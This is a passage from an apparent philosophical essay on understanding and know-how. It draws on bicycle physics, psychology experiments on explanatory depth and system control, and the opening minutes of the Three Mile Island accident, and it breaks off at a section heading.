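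They stay upright on a straight road by a related trick. Whenever the bicycle starts to fall to one side, the rider steers towards that side, which brings the wheels back under her. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, made this his example of knowledge that people have but cannot put into words. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he gave the rule that a cyclist's path obeys. For a given angle of tilt, the curvature of the path is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. If θ is the tilt, v the speed, r the radius of the curve and g the acceleration due to gravity, then

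1/r = g tan θ / v²

Gravity tends to pull a rider tilted at angle θ further over, with an effect proportional to g sin θ. Riding at speed v in a curve of radius r tends to throw her back up, with an effect proportional to (v²/r) cos θ. Setting the two equal gives the rule r = v²/(g tan θ). At 5 metres per second and a tilt of 10 degrees, she needs a curve with a radius of about 14 metres. At twice the speed and the same tilt, she needs a radius four times as large.

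Nobody learns to ride from this formula, and few people who can ride have heard of it. A beginner who knew it by heart still could not measure her tilt and work out the curve before she hit the ground. Polanyi added that she would fall off even if she could, because the formula omits other factors that matter in practice.

The physics turned out to be harder than the rule suggests. Many bicycles stay upright without a rider if someone pushes them off fast enough, and experimental bicycles that are hard to ride tend not to do this. Textbooks explained this stability by two effects. The spinning front wheel acts as a gyroscope, which tends to turn the handlebars to the right when the bicycle leans right. The wheel also touches the ground a few centimetres behind the point where the steering axis would meet it, so it trails like the castor on a shopping trolley. Kooijman, Meijaard and colleagues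 (2011), in *A Bicycle Can Be Self-Stable Without Gyroscopic or Caster Effects*, built a bicycle that had neither. Extra wheels spinning backwards cancelled the gyroscopic effect, and the front wheel touched the ground 4 millimetres ahead of the steering axis. Above about 2.3 metres per second, the bicycle coasted upright and recovered when someone knocked it sideways. They also calculated that some designs with both effects fall over at every speed.

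Their machine steers into a fall partly because the mass at the front sits low and ahead of the steering axis. A low mass topples faster than a high one, as a short pencil topples faster than a broomstick, and because a hinge joins the two halves of the bicycle, the front swings towards the side on which it is falling. But steering towards a fall does not guarantee stability, and Kooijman and colleagues found no simple physical explanation of why the bicycle steers by the right amount at the right time. They can calculate from a bicycle's measurements whether it will stay up, so they can answer many what-if questions. Elgin, who does not regard calculation as second-rate, could say that they understand bicycle stability very well. The researchers seem to also want an explanation short enough to take in at once, and Scientific American's *A Bicycle Built for None* reported that the old question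 still had no clean answer.

Riders managed perfectly well while the standard explanation was wrong, so their skill cannot have depended on it.

### Where the chain goes

In *The science of cycology* (2006), the psychologist Rebecca Lawson tested whether people knew how the main parts of a bicycle fit together, which is much simpler than what physicists have only recently worked out. She gave people a sketch of a bicycle without the pedals, the chain and part of the frame, and asked them to draw the missing parts. They then picked the correct frame, pedals and chain from sets of four pictures, so that nobody would fail just because they drew badly. She counted only mistakes that would have seriously impaired the bicycle, such as a frame that joins the front wheel to the back wheel and makes steering impossible. The table gives the share of each group who made at least one such mistake.

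| Group | People | Mistake in drawing | Mistake in choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 81 | 44% | 40% |
| Non-experts told to think about how a bicycle works | 94 | 60% | 55% |
| Non-experts with a real bicycle in front of them | 58 | 16% | 12% |
| Cycling experts | 68 | 9% | 13% |

Most of the non-experts cycled rarely or never, but 97 per cent of the participants who said this had learned to ride, and 45 per cent owned a bicycle. More than a third of the first group drew the chain in the wrong place, mostly by looping it round both wheels, where it would have to stretch every time the rider steered.

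Lawson had told the second group to think about what the pedals and chain do and how a rider steers. The hint did not help, and the group did worse than the first. Lawson attributes this mainly to the group's larger share of women, since among the non-experts women made about three times as many mistakes as men. She could not establish why women made more mistakes. Men reported more experience repairing bicycles, but this did not seem to explain the whole difference.

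Frequent riding does not seem to explain the experts' low error rates, though the numbers are small. The thirty people in the first two groups (of 175) who rode at least once a month did about as badly as the others, and the seven experts who rode less than once a week did about as well as the other experts. Lawson found many of her experts through cycling organisations, whose members presumably also repair bicycles and talk about them. She points out that a rider has to know that pushing the top pedal forward and down moves the bicycle forward, but doesn't have to know what the chain then does.

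Lawson's test may have partly measured memory rather than understanding. People who could look at a real bicycle made few mistakes, and many of the others had probably never memorised what one looks like, since they could see one in any street. But poor memory does not explain why so many accepted a chain round both wheels. Anyone who asked what would happen to the chain in a bend could have ruled it out without remembering anything. One participant wrote afterwards, "I did not think long enough about the front wheel turning". The good results may not show understanding either, because people who had a bicycle in front of them could have copied the chain without any idea of what it is for.

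Lawson describes a mistake of her own that illustrates the same point. She is a regular scuba diver, and on one trip she offered to swim out to a boat and fetch the weight belts for herself and two friends. She put on her own belt, took another in each hand, slipped into the water and sank. She had carried such belts for years and knew that her own was weighted to leave her only just afloat. She had all the facts she needed and could explain at once what had gone wrong, but before getting in she had not worked out that the extra belts would sink her. In Elgin's terms, she was able to use what she knew but didn't, whereas the geometry student lacked that ability.

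### The illusion of explanatory depth

On a scale from 1 to 7, the people in Lawson's first group rated their knowledge of how bicycles work at 4.6 on average before they drew anything and 4.5 afterwards. One might have expected a larger drop from people who had just drawn a bicycle that could not be steered. The ratings still had some value, since people who rated themselves higher made somewhat fewer mistakes.

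Lawson was following up a 2002 study by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. They first taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. The participants rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a zip or a can opener. For four of these, they then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. They suggested that people confuse what they already know with what they could work out by looking at the object, which would make the illusion particularly strong for machines with visible parts.

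People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Children in the second and fourth years of school also overestimated their understanding of devices, but not their knowledge of procedures. So people are fairly good at judging whether they know how to do something, but rather bad at judging whether they understand how something works. An obvious reason is that people have usually tried the procedures they claim to know, but few have tried to explain how a device works.

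People may also mistake knowing how to use something for knowing how it works. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, people who find a question about mechanism hard may answer an easier one about use, and English makes this easy because the same words can ask either question. A man who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect his telephone to a wireless speaker wants to know which button to press, not how radio waves work. If he later rates his understanding of how the speaker works, he may be rating his ability to use it. Lawson's riders may likewise have rated their ability to ride a bicycle.

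Later experiments have confirmed that people rate their understanding lower after trying to explain something, but have made the reason less clear. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) had people rate their understanding of six things, explain one, and then rate all six again. After trying to explain a zip, people also claimed to know less about other devices and, in a later experiment, about how snow forms. Failing to explain a zip cannot have revealed a gap in their knowledge of snow. Ratings also fell, by about half as much, in a control group that only copied out a description of a room. Meyers and colleagues conclude that some of the usual effect comes from being asked twice. The rest might be a general, perhaps reasonable, loss of confidence, so a drop in someone's rating is poor evidence of what she has discovered about zips. Lawson's drawings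 avoid this problem because she scored them against actual bicycles.

A popular extension of the idea to politics is less well supported. Philip Fernbach and others reported in 2013 that people became more moderate in their views after trying to explain how a political policy would work. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* reports three preregistered attempts to repeat the findings, all of which failed. Learning that they understand something less well than they thought apparently does little to change people's politics.

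Specialists may also have an illusion of understanding. Keil (2003) grants that most scientists have a deep knowledge of causes within their own narrow fields, but Petri Ylikoski, in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, looks for the illusion in science itself. Easy access to other people's knowledge may make the illusion worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people count whatever they could get from a search engine or an AI system as their own knowledge.

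These results fit De Regt's claim that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. A person who rates herself a 5 and then puts the chain round both wheels has the feeling without the understanding. The reverse case is harder to study, but Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, gives a plausible example. A climate scientist is very good at building models but thinks she is not, because of a systematic bias against her social group. If she can build a model and draw the right conclusions from it, her low opinion of herself hardly seems a reason to deny that she understands it. De Regt ties understanding to what a scientist can do with a theory. He calls a theory intelligible to her if its qualities help her use it, for example to build models. This again raises the question of which abilities count as understanding.

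### What it is to know how

Whether understanding could be a kind of know-how depends on what know-how is. Ryle, who made the distinction between knowing how and knowing that famous in the 1940s, was attacking the idea that acting intelligently means first consulting a proposition, such as a rule, and then acting on it. A person can consult a rule well or badly, since she has to choose the right rule and see that it applies now. If doing this intelligently required her to consult a second rule first, she would need a third rule for the second, and so on without end, and she would never start riding. So people must sometimes act intelligently without first consulting a proposition.

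Ryle concluded that know-how is a complicated disposition that shows itself in many ways. A good cyclist, for example, brakes earlier in the wet, leans further in a tight bend and stands on the pedals over cobbles. Ryle described a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and maxim he can think of. The opponent learns them all and can recite them, but still plays stupidly.

Stanley and Williamson argued in 2001 that know-how is propositional knowledge, a view now known as intellectualism. As Gordon summarises their definition, a person knows how to do something if and only if, roughly, there is a way for her to do it and she knows that it is a way for her to do it. They reply to Ryle that a person can use knowledge without first contemplating it. Someone who knows that turning the knob opens the door can turn it on her way out while thinking of something else, so Ryle's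 regress never starts. Intellectualism also easily explains why a cyclist who has broken both arms still seems to know how to ride, even though she cannot do it.

Stanley and Williamson's definition has trouble with beginners. In their own example, Hannah cannot ride a bicycle, and a friend points to a man riding one and tells her that this is a way for her to ride. This is true, and Hannah believes it, but she still does not know how to ride. They answer that she does not know this truth under a "practical mode of presentation", but it is hard to say what that mode is. If thinking of a way of riding "practically" amounts to being able to ride that way, their definition relies on the ability it was supposed to replace.

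Löwenstein (2017), in *Know-how as Competence*, thinks that both sides have mistaken one part of know-how for all of it. According to him, a person who knows how to do something has the ability to do it, has some propositional knowledge about doing it, and is guided by an understanding of what it takes to do it well. Lawson's riders can meet these conditions despite understanding so little about bicycles, because Löwenstein requires an understanding of the activity, not of the machine. He treats this understanding as a capacity to assess performances. A rider can tell a wobbly start from a clean one, and know when she took the last bend too fast, without knowing where the chain goes.

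Elgin agrees with Ryle that know-how involves dispositions but adds a normative element. Meg lacks this element because she stops at New York's red lights out of fear, not because of the law. Elgin does not require drivers to recite the law at each junction, which would bring back Ryle's regress, but the law must be part of why they stop.

Gordon doubts that a defender of Ryle needs this addition. Suppose someone has spent many hours driving in Antarctica and can reliably keep a car on the road, but only when the road is solid ice. Nobody would call her a competent driver, because people care about driving on ordinary roads. Gordon takes from Ernest Sosa the idea that a competence is a disposition to succeed in the conditions that matter to us. Competence so defined already includes a standard, and a person can meet it without following a rule.

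Gordon also thinks that rules cannot explain the most impressive displays of know-how. In 1909 the Swedish skater Ulrich Salchow first performed the Salchow jump in competition. No standard of good skating at the time included such a jump, so he could not have performed it to meet one, yet he plainly showed that he knew how to skate. Elgin can partly answer this. Salchow presumably meant to land upright and under control, as earlier skaters did, and in 1993 she had already described understanding as including the ability to challenge a discipline's constraints "effectively". But Gordon is right to the extent that a person who changes the rules is not following them.

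Elgin's and Gordon's accounts may agree about Meg. At four in the morning, with no other car in sight and nothing to fear, she would probably turn right on red, as she does at home. A driver who knew the law would wait. Elgin can say that the law plays no part in what Meg does, and Gordon can say that Meg's disposition fails in conditions relevant to the law. On both accounts, a what-if question distinguishes Meg from a law-abiding New Yorker, although both stop at the same lights all day.

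### Skill with a bicycle and skill with ideas about it

A rider is skilled at moving and balancing a bicycle. On Elgin's account, understanding a bicycle also takes skill, but the skill is in using claims, drawings and models of bicycles. A person with this skill notices that a chain around both wheels would have to stretch, and can say what would happen if the front wheel were heavier. In *True Enough*, Elgin describes this as knowing how to "wield one's commitments". Understanding can therefore require know-how, but because it is a different skill from riding, no amount of riding is enough for it.

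The difference appears as soon as someone changes the machine. Gears in the steering column, for example, could make the wheel turn left when the rider turns the handlebars right. An engineer who had never learned to ride could predict that a rider who started to fall would turn the handlebars toward the fall, which would steer the wheel away from it and bring her down. An experienced cyclist who had never thought about steering might fall off several times before she saw why. But on an ordinary bicycle, only the cyclist would get across loose gravel, however good the engineer's equations were.

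Being able to ride a bicycle can still help someone understand how it works. A cyclist who bends her body to the left while riding straight ahead, so that the bicycle leans to the right, can feel the handlebars pull to the right. Thousands of riders had presumably felt this pull before David Jones, who in 1970 reported his attempts to build a bicycle that nobody could ride. Jones treated it as a clue to how bicycles balance and asked what it depended on.

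Emily Sullivan doubts that abilities set understanding apart from knowledge, and she would also object to calling the engineer's skill know-how. In "Understanding: not know-how" (2018), she grants that someone who understands why something is so can construct explanations, draw conclusions and answer questions. But she argues that these are cognitive abilities, which differ from the practical abilities people mean by "know-how".

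She is right to distinguish the two groups of abilities, but both seem to be know-how. Löwenstein points out that people know how to solve mathematical problems as well as how to do practical things. Drawing conclusions can be taught and practised, and some people do it badly, as the geometry student did. Stanley and Williamson's view gives better support for her doubt about abilities. If they are right that know-how is propositional knowledge, then showing that understanding is know-how would show that it is propositional knowledge too. Elgin and Hills can therefore use abilities to separate understanding from knowledge only if Ryle, or someone with a similar view, is right about know-how.

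### Practical understanding

Some philosophers think that practical skill involves a kind of understanding. In *The Unity of Understanding*, Bengson (2017) objects that others treat the understanding of scientists and that of musicians or mechanics as unrelated things that share only a name. He lists features that any understanding has and argues that skill has all of them. For example, what a person understands makes sense to her, and her grasp of it is coherent and orderly, comes in degrees, deserves praise, and is more than a feeling of comprehension.

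In his view, know-how alone does not amount to understanding. A novice may know how to use a fretsaw, a saw with a thin blade for cutting curves, and still catch the blade and bang the frame against the wood. The novice's grasp is limited, whereas a master can adapt to a different saw or an unfamiliar piece of wood. By this standard, most of the people who had learned to ride but seldom did so only know how to ride, while a courier who can take any bicycle through any traffic with any load understands riding.

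That seems a fair use of the word, but it does not follow that the courier understands the bicycle. Bengson does not suggest this, since he treats practical and theoretical understanding as distinct forms of one thing. The courier grasps a method. According to Stuart, Bengson thinks that practical understanding is an intellectual grasp of a method, which includes appreciating how each step leads to the next.

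Stuart thinks this comes too late. He cites Luana Poliseli's four-year study of ecologists, which found that they often acquired their skills before anyone had made the methods explicit. Somebody has to master a new technique by trial and error before there are any steps to appreciate. But Stuart also refuses to identify understanding with ability. Most people can see what is in front of them, but this ability deserves no praise and gives them no understanding. A radiologist's ability to find a tumour in an X-ray is better, because she learned it through deliberate practice and can control how she uses it. Stuart follows Carlotta Pavese in calling such abilities skills.

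Stuart defines pragmatic understanding of a system as having the skills to manipulate it or its parts robustly and successfully to achieve one's goals, and deserving credit for having gained those skills. A person with this understanding knows the range of things she can do with the system, as a pianist understands what a piano offers her. Stuart thinks chemists who skilfully measured what goes into combustion and what comes out had pragmatic understanding, even if they described their aims in terms of phlogiston.

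On this definition, Lawson's better riders did understand bicycles, including any who drew the chain round both wheels. This is mostly a choice about how to use the word "understand" rather than a disagreement with her findings. Stuart distinguishes pragmatic understanding from understanding why something happens and from understanding a subject. He argues that the other two generally require some pragmatic understanding, because grasping an explanation takes skill with the concepts in it. For example, understanding how the pedals drive the back wheel takes skill with the idea of a chain that pulls, which a person could have without ever having sat on a bicycle.

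Stuart's requirement of credit is more doubtful. He concludes from it that AI systems cannot currently have pragmatic understanding, whatever they can do, because on what he describes as the majority view in the philosophy of AI, they cannot be responsible for anything. The requirement also has an odd consequence for people. Suppose a surgeon could give someone a radiologist's skill at reading scans in an afternoon. The patient would find the same tumours as a radiologist who had trained for years, and could respond in the same way to unfamiliar images, but she would have done nothing to deserve praise. Stuart would have to say that only the trained radiologist had pragmatic understanding. A hospital choosing between them would have no reason to prefer the trained radiologist, and it is hard to see what the patient lacks apart from the credit.

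## Running a simulated factory and a control panel

Lawson scored her riders' drawings of bicycles but did not measure how well they rode. To find out how closely the ability to operate a system is related to knowledge about it, researchers have to measure both in the same people. Two pairs of psychologists did this in the early 1980s, using systems simple enough to describe completely.

### The sugar factory

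Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, asked people to run small systems on a computer. The best known is a sugar factory. In each round the player hires between 100 and 1,200 workers, and the screen shows how many tons of sugar the factory has produced. Her task is to reach a target, usually 9,000 tons, and stay there. Nobody tells her the equation that determines the output:

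Pₜ = 2Wₜ − Pₜ₋₁

W is the workforce in hundreds, Pₜ is the new output in thousands of tons, and Pₜ₋₁ is the previous round's output. The program raises any result below 1 to 1 and lowers any result above 12 to 12. Suppose the factory has been producing 6,000 tons, and the player guesses that 900 workers will make 9,000.

| Round | Last output | Workers hired | Calculation | New output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
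| 1 | 6,000 | 900 | 18 − 6 = 12 | 12,000 |
| 2 | 12,000 | 900 | 18 − 12 = 6 | 6,000 |
| 3 | 6,000 | 700 | 14 − 6 = 8 | 8,000 |

If she kept hiring 900 workers, the output would alternate between 12,000 and 6,000 tons forever, because the equation turns every surplus over 9,000 into an equal shortfall in the next round. The right number of workers is a tenth of the midpoint between the last output and the target, both in tons. After 6,000 tons that would be 750 workers, so 700 or 800 will do. To make the pattern harder to spot, the program also moves the output up or down by 1,000 tons in about two rounds out of three, and anything from 8,000 to 10,000 tons counts as hitting the target.

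Afterwards the players answered written questions, such as what would happen if a manager with a workforce of 600 and an output of 6,000 tons now hired 900 workers. The answer is 12,000 tons, as in round 1. Berry and Broadbent found that practice made people significantly better at controlling the systems but no better at answering questions about them. Verbal instruction improved people's answers, but it improved their control only when they also had to talk through what they were doing as they played.

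The instructed players who played in silence seem like the geometry student, who knew the sentences but could not use them. The practised players are more puzzling, because they had evidently learned something about the factory that their answers to the questions did not show.

Players who controlled the systems better tended to answer the questions worse. The correlation between the two scores was negative in nine of ten conditions and averaged −0.31, on a scale from −1 to 1. Broadbent and others took this as a sign of two ways of learning that interfere with each other. One is selective and takes effort, and people can report what they have learned by it. The other is passively collecting information about which events go together, and people find it hard to put what they have learned this way into words.

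### A table of remembered rounds

Perhaps the practised players had remembered what worked. A player who hires 700 workers after an output of 6,000 tons and gets 8,000 can do the same the next time she sees 6,000, without knowing why it works. Dienes and Fahey, in *The role of implicit memory in controlling a dynamic system*, describe their 1995 experiment as evidence for this. They concluded that people learn to control such a system by building a look-up table, a store of particular situations with the response that succeeded in each.

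Such a table may need only twelve entries. The factory has twelve possible outputs and twelve possible workforces, which makes 144 combinations, but somebody who only ever wants 9,000 tons needs just one good choice of workforce for each output. With these she could do as well as a player who knew the equation. If the random changes go up and down equally often, either player could be on target in about 25 rounds out of 30.

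Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, used the same idea to explain the odd correlation (this is the Berry of the original experiments). A good player soon stays near the target and keeps seeing the same few combinations. A bad player strays further and sees more of the 144 combinations. Since the written questions sample all of them, the bad player is more likely to have met the case in question, and so scores better. This explanation doesn't require two competing kinds of learning.

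Buchner and colleagues tested this on 38 students in Bonn, who played two blocks of thirty rounds and then answered twelve questions. In the second block, students who hit the target more often had seen fewer different combinations (a correlation of −0.40), and students who had seen more combinations gave more correct answers (0.37). The students correctly answered 56 per cent of the questions about combinations they had met and 39 per cent of the rest. The correlation between hitting the target and answering correctly was negative but very weak here (−0.10), and could have been due to chance. Buchner and colleagues think it was weak because some students had learned hardly anything and others had learned so much that they did well on both measures.

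In their second experiment, half of about 80 students kept one target for three blocks of twenty rounds, while the others got a new target in each block. The students with changing targets answered fewer questions correctly, 8.2 out of 24 against 9.7, even though they had seen more of the combinations in the table, about 40 against 31, and so should have done better. Perhaps they had seen too many combinations too rarely to remember them. They were relatively good at questions about hiring 100 or 1,200 workers, where the output goes to its minimum or maximum whatever it was before. They could answer these without having seen the particular case, so they seem to have learned a simple rule as well as remembering individual rounds.

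David Shanks and Mark St John had argued in 1994 that researchers can't conclude that people are unable to report what they have learned unless the questions cover the information people actually use. A player who has learned what workforce to hire after each output can answer "What would you do now?", but the questionnaire was about what would follow from a workforce she might never have chosen.

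This means the correlation isn't evidence for two competing systems, but it doesn't show that players can report everything they use. Buchner and colleagues suggest that players mostly search their memory deliberately, and rely on a sense of familiarity when the search fails. Dienes and Fahey found in their later experiment that people did better in situations they had met before, whether or not they recognised them. If so, players use at least part of the table without being aware of it.

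How much the players had learned is also uncertain. The students in Bonn averaged 7.6 hits out of 30 in the first block and 9.1 in the second, a gain too small to rule out chance. In the second experiment, though, students who kept one target improved clearly, from 4.8 hits out of 20 to 7.8. Buchner and colleagues then simulated 5,000 players who hired 900 workers in every round, regardless of output. Because of the random changes, these players hit the target an average of 10.3 times out of 30. Five of the 38 students had said that one should keep to about 900 workers. A score of nine or ten is therefore weak evidence that anyone has learned how the factory responds. The original players scored somewhat higher and improved more, so their results are better evidence of learning.

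The evidence still supports a more modest claim than two systems of learning. In their review of the field, Dienes and Berry (1997) conclude that people can learn to reach and hold a target without being able to describe freely how to make the decisions. Such people may still know something about the system without being able to explain it. Someone who remembers that 700 workers hit the target after 6,000 tons knows a fact about the factory, and after enough practice she may know a dozen such facts, but she doesn't know the relation that produced them. If the owner wanted 3,000 tons next month, a player with the equation would know at once to hire halfway between the last output and 3,000, while she would have to learn a new set of facts.

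The results with changing targets support this a little. In the last block, students who had kept a single target hit it 7.8 times out of 20, while students who had just been given their third target hit it 6.3 times. The gap is small, but about what one would expect if much of what they had learned was specific to one target.

### The control panel

The factory experiments mostly had people control the system first and then tested what they knew about it. *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (Kieras and Bovair, 1983) instead started with knowledge and examined how it affected control. The device was a panel with a power switch, a three-position selector, two push buttons and four indicator lights. The operator had to make the last light flash.

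Forty students learned ten procedures for doing this. Twenty learned them by rote. The other twenty first read how the device worked, in a story based on *Star Trek*, and had to pass a quiz on it. In the story, power flows from the starship into an energy booster, and from there into a main and a secondary accumulator. The selector connects one accumulator to a bank of weapons called phasers, and that accumulator's button fires them. One light shows whether the booster is working and another whether the main accumulator is, but the secondary accumulator has no light. In reality, a laboratory computer switched the panel's lights as such a circuit would have.

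Two of the procedures were for normal operation and eight for breakdowns. If the main accumulator had failed, for instance, the student had to turn the selector to the secondary one and press the other button. Kieras and Bovair made some procedures longer than necessary to see which students would shorten them. If the booster light stays off after the power goes on, nothing further along can receive power, so the operator might as well report a fault immediately. But the students learned to turn the selector and press the button first.

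| Measure | Rote group | Group that had learned how the device worked |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 270 seconds | 194 seconds |
| Correct procedures, all tests | 67% | 80% |
| Correct procedures after a week | 71% | 78% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 20.1 seconds | 16.8 seconds |
| Shortcuts taken after a week, where one existed | 16% | 48% |

The groups differed most in their use of shortcuts, which is also the most informative difference about understanding. Both groups had received the same training in the same long procedures, and neither had been shown a shorter one. A student has a reason to skip pressing the button if she knows that it releases power from an accumulator and that no power can have reached the accumulator. She has no such reason if she knows only that pressing the button comes third.

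The story also shortened learning time mainly where it gave a reason for what to do. The rote group took two to three times as long as the other group on the procedures that first required switching to the other accumulator. On most of the remaining procedures, the two groups did not differ reliably.

However, the story took the students 19 minutes on average to learn and saved them just under 13 minutes over the ten procedures, so training would have been quicker without it. At that rate, the time saved would have matched the time spent learning the story after about fifteen procedures.

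Knowing the story also did some harm. Students who knew it more often stopped without pressing a firing button, having wrongly concluded that the device could not work. This made up 28 per cent of their errors but only 5 per cent of the rote group's. Nearly everybody in both groups got one breakdown wrong. If the main accumulator's light is on but the phasers don't fire, the phasers themselves must be at fault and trying the other accumulator is pointless, but most students tried it anyway. They had apparently reduced the procedures to "if one accumulator fails, try the other", and the students who knew the story did not check this rule against it. Lawson made the same kind of mistake with her diving weights.

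In a second study, Kieras and Bovair taught no procedures. Ten students had to work out how to operate the panel while thinking aloud, and five of them had learned the story first. These five made the light flash after about seven actions, and the shortest procedure using the main accumulator takes seven. Four of the other five needed an average of 26 actions to find the secondary accumulator's procedure, which takes five. They tried the controls from left to right, or in every combination, and pressed buttons with the power off. One of the students who had learned the story also tried to fire with the power off, but he did so to see whether the accumulators still held some charge.

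When the device broke down, the students without the story began to think that it was random or that the experimenters were tricking them. One believed that it would never work twice in a row. Yet by their third run through the breakdowns they averaged 8.2 actions, close to the 8.4 that the others had averaged on their second. An observer counting actions at that point could not have told the two groups apart, although only one group had an account of why the actions worked.

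### Which part of the explanation helped

The story might have helped because it was more fun than a list of steps, because it described what each component was for, or because it showed which control belonged to which component. Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, separated these possibilities by giving thirty students four different introductions before they tried to work out the procedures.

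One group got the diagram with the full starship story. A second group got the same diagram without the story, in which power ran from a source through a "buffer" and two "activators" to a "pulser", parts whose functions are hard to guess from their names. A third group read several pages on the physics of phasers, with matter and antimatter, dilithium crystals and collapsing energon rings, but learned nothing about the controls. The last group got no explanation. The table shows the average number of actions each group needed.

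| | Without the starship | With the starship |
|---|---|---|
| No account of what the controls do | 24.3 | 17.7 |
| An account of what the controls do | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Only knowing the pattern of connections made a clear difference. Knowing the physics may have helped slightly, but with five students in each of the two upper groups, the difference could easily be due to chance. Students who knew only that a buffer feeds two activators did exactly as well as those who knew what an accumulator is and why a phaser needs one.

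This agrees with the view that understanding a system means grasping how its parts depend on one another, since that was all the second group had. But their understanding was very limited. They could not explain why there are two activators, whereas students with the full explanation could say that one alone would overheat if the crew used it continuously. Kieras measured only how easily people found the procedures, and the connections were enough for that. An engineer who had to design a better panel would want the rest of the explanation. As with the child and the house fire, how much a person needs to understand depends on what she has to do.

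The result may also explain why instruction helped at the panel but not, by itself, in the factory. Kieras and Bovair argue that knowing how a device works improves operation only if the operator can infer from it what to do next. At the panel, she can trace the power along the diagram. In the factory, she has to work out from what she was told how many workers to use, and do so again every round from a different starting point. Buchner and colleagues mention an experiment with a similar system in which players improved after being given a simple rule of thumb for choosing their next move, which is easier to apply than a description of the system.

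### When the routine changes

Most operators never need this kind of understanding. People can call another continent without knowing how a telephone exchange works, and Kieras and Bovair think a model of the exchange would be of no use to them, because the procedures are few and fairly obvious from the telephone itself. *The Role of Prior Knowledge in Operating Equipment from Written Instructions* (Kieras, 1985) reports what students could say from memory about everyday electronic devices. The students largely agreed on what each device was for and how to operate it. Their accounts of how the devices worked inside were sketchy and inconsistent, more so for a television set than for simpler devices, though presumably they could all use a television.

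People can therefore get much better at controlling a system without an account of how it works, at least when the same situations recur and each attempt gets a quick result. An account is most useful when the routine has to change because a part has failed, the goal is new, or the operator has to reconstruct a forgotten step. The evidence comes from students who spent an hour or two with toy systems that nobody could damage, so we can infer little from it about how large the benefit would be in a real plant.

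Experts usually have both the procedures and an account of how the system works, so it is hard to tell which their skill comes from. Kieras and Bovair suspect that experts rarely use the account, because long experience has given them a procedure for almost everything, including most breakdowns. If that is right, an expert's performance on an ordinary day, or in a breakdown she has rehearsed, is poor evidence of how well she understands the system.

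## Reactor operators at Three Mile Island

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, a crew of four was running Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. All four were licensed, and they had run the plant without trouble on ordinary nights. Then a valve stuck open, and within five minutes they had cut back the emergency cooling that would have made up for the leak. The reactor's core partly melted. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the small release of radioactivity had no detectable effect on anyone's health. A commission appointed by President Carter and chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny reconstructed the morning almost minute by minute in its October 1979 report, *The Need for Change*.

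### What the water level depends on

The core is a bundle of fuel rods standing in water inside a steel vessel. Pumps drive this water round a closed circuit, through steam generators where it heats a second circuit that turns the turbine. The water in the first circuit is at roughly 300 degrees Celsius and stays liquid only because it is under about 150 times atmospheric pressure. Shutting down the reactor stops the chain reaction in seconds, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, at first with about 6 per cent of full power. The core therefore needs water long after the reactor is off.

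The pressure comes from the pressurizer, a tall tank joined to the circuit. It is normally the only part of the circuit that contains steam, which sits above the water as a cushion. If the pressure rises too high, a relief valve at the top of the tank lets steam out. If it falls too low, emergency pumps force more water in.

Operators judged how much water the whole circuit held by the level in the pressurizer. The reactor vessel had no level gauge of its own because, as the NRC explains, it was always full in normal operation. The pressurizer level is a reliable guide while the rest of the circuit is full of liquid, because any water gained or lost changes that level. But if steam forms elsewhere in the circuit, it pushes water into the pressurizer, and the level can rise while the circuit is emptying. In normal operation, an operator who knows that the guide is reliable only when the rest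 of the circuit is full of liquid will read the gauge and act in the same way as one who doesn't.

### The first six minutes

Shortly after 4:00 the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped. The steam generators could no longer remove enough of the reactor's heat, so the pressure rose and the relief valve opened, as designed. Eight seconds into the accident the reactor shut down automatically. Five seconds later the pressure had dropped far enough for the valve to close, and a light on the control panel went out. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. But the light showed only whether current was flowing to hold the valve open. The current had stopped, and the valve had jammed open. To suspect a leak at this point, an operator would have had to know what the light was connected to and that the valve could stay open after the current stopped.

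Backup pumps had meanwhile started up to feed the steam generators, but someone had left a valve closed on each of their two lines. A maintenance tag hid one of the two warning lights, and nobody has explained why the operators missed the other. NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days after the accident, listed the closed valves first among six human, design and mechanical failures. An operator found and opened the valves after eight minutes. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the delay had little effect on the outcome, though it distracted the crew at a critical time.

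Two minutes into the accident, the pressure in the reactor circuit had fallen so low that the emergency pumps came on automatically, adding about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute. The level in the pressurizer kept rising. The operators' instructors had taught them never to let the circuit "go solid", or fill completely with water. This was sensible because water hardly compresses, so without a cushion of steam a small change in temperature can cause a large, damaging change in pressure. About two and a half minutes after the emergency pumps started, Edward Frederick, one of the operators, turned one off and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He later told the Commission that the rising level "led me to believe that the high pressure injection was excessive".

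Frederick understood the reasons behind the step he was following. He knew that pumping water into a full circuit raises the level, and he knew why a full pressurizer was dangerous. But he missed that a high level can have another cause. The falling pressure reading was a reason to look for one, because water filling a closed circuit squeezes the steam cushion and raises the pressure. The Commission thought that the falling pressure, together with a steady temperature, should have alerted the crew to a loss of coolant.

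Five and a half minutes into the accident, the reactor's cooling water began to boil. At the reactor's normal pressure, water boils at about 340 degrees Celsius, but the pressure had dropped to roughly 90 atmospheres, which lowered the boiling point to a little over 300. Anyone who compared the temperature and pressure gauges with a table of boiling points could have seen that the water was boiling. Steam pushed water from the rest of the circuit into the pressurizer. The operators saw the level there rise even higher and started draining water out.

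### Two hours of leaking

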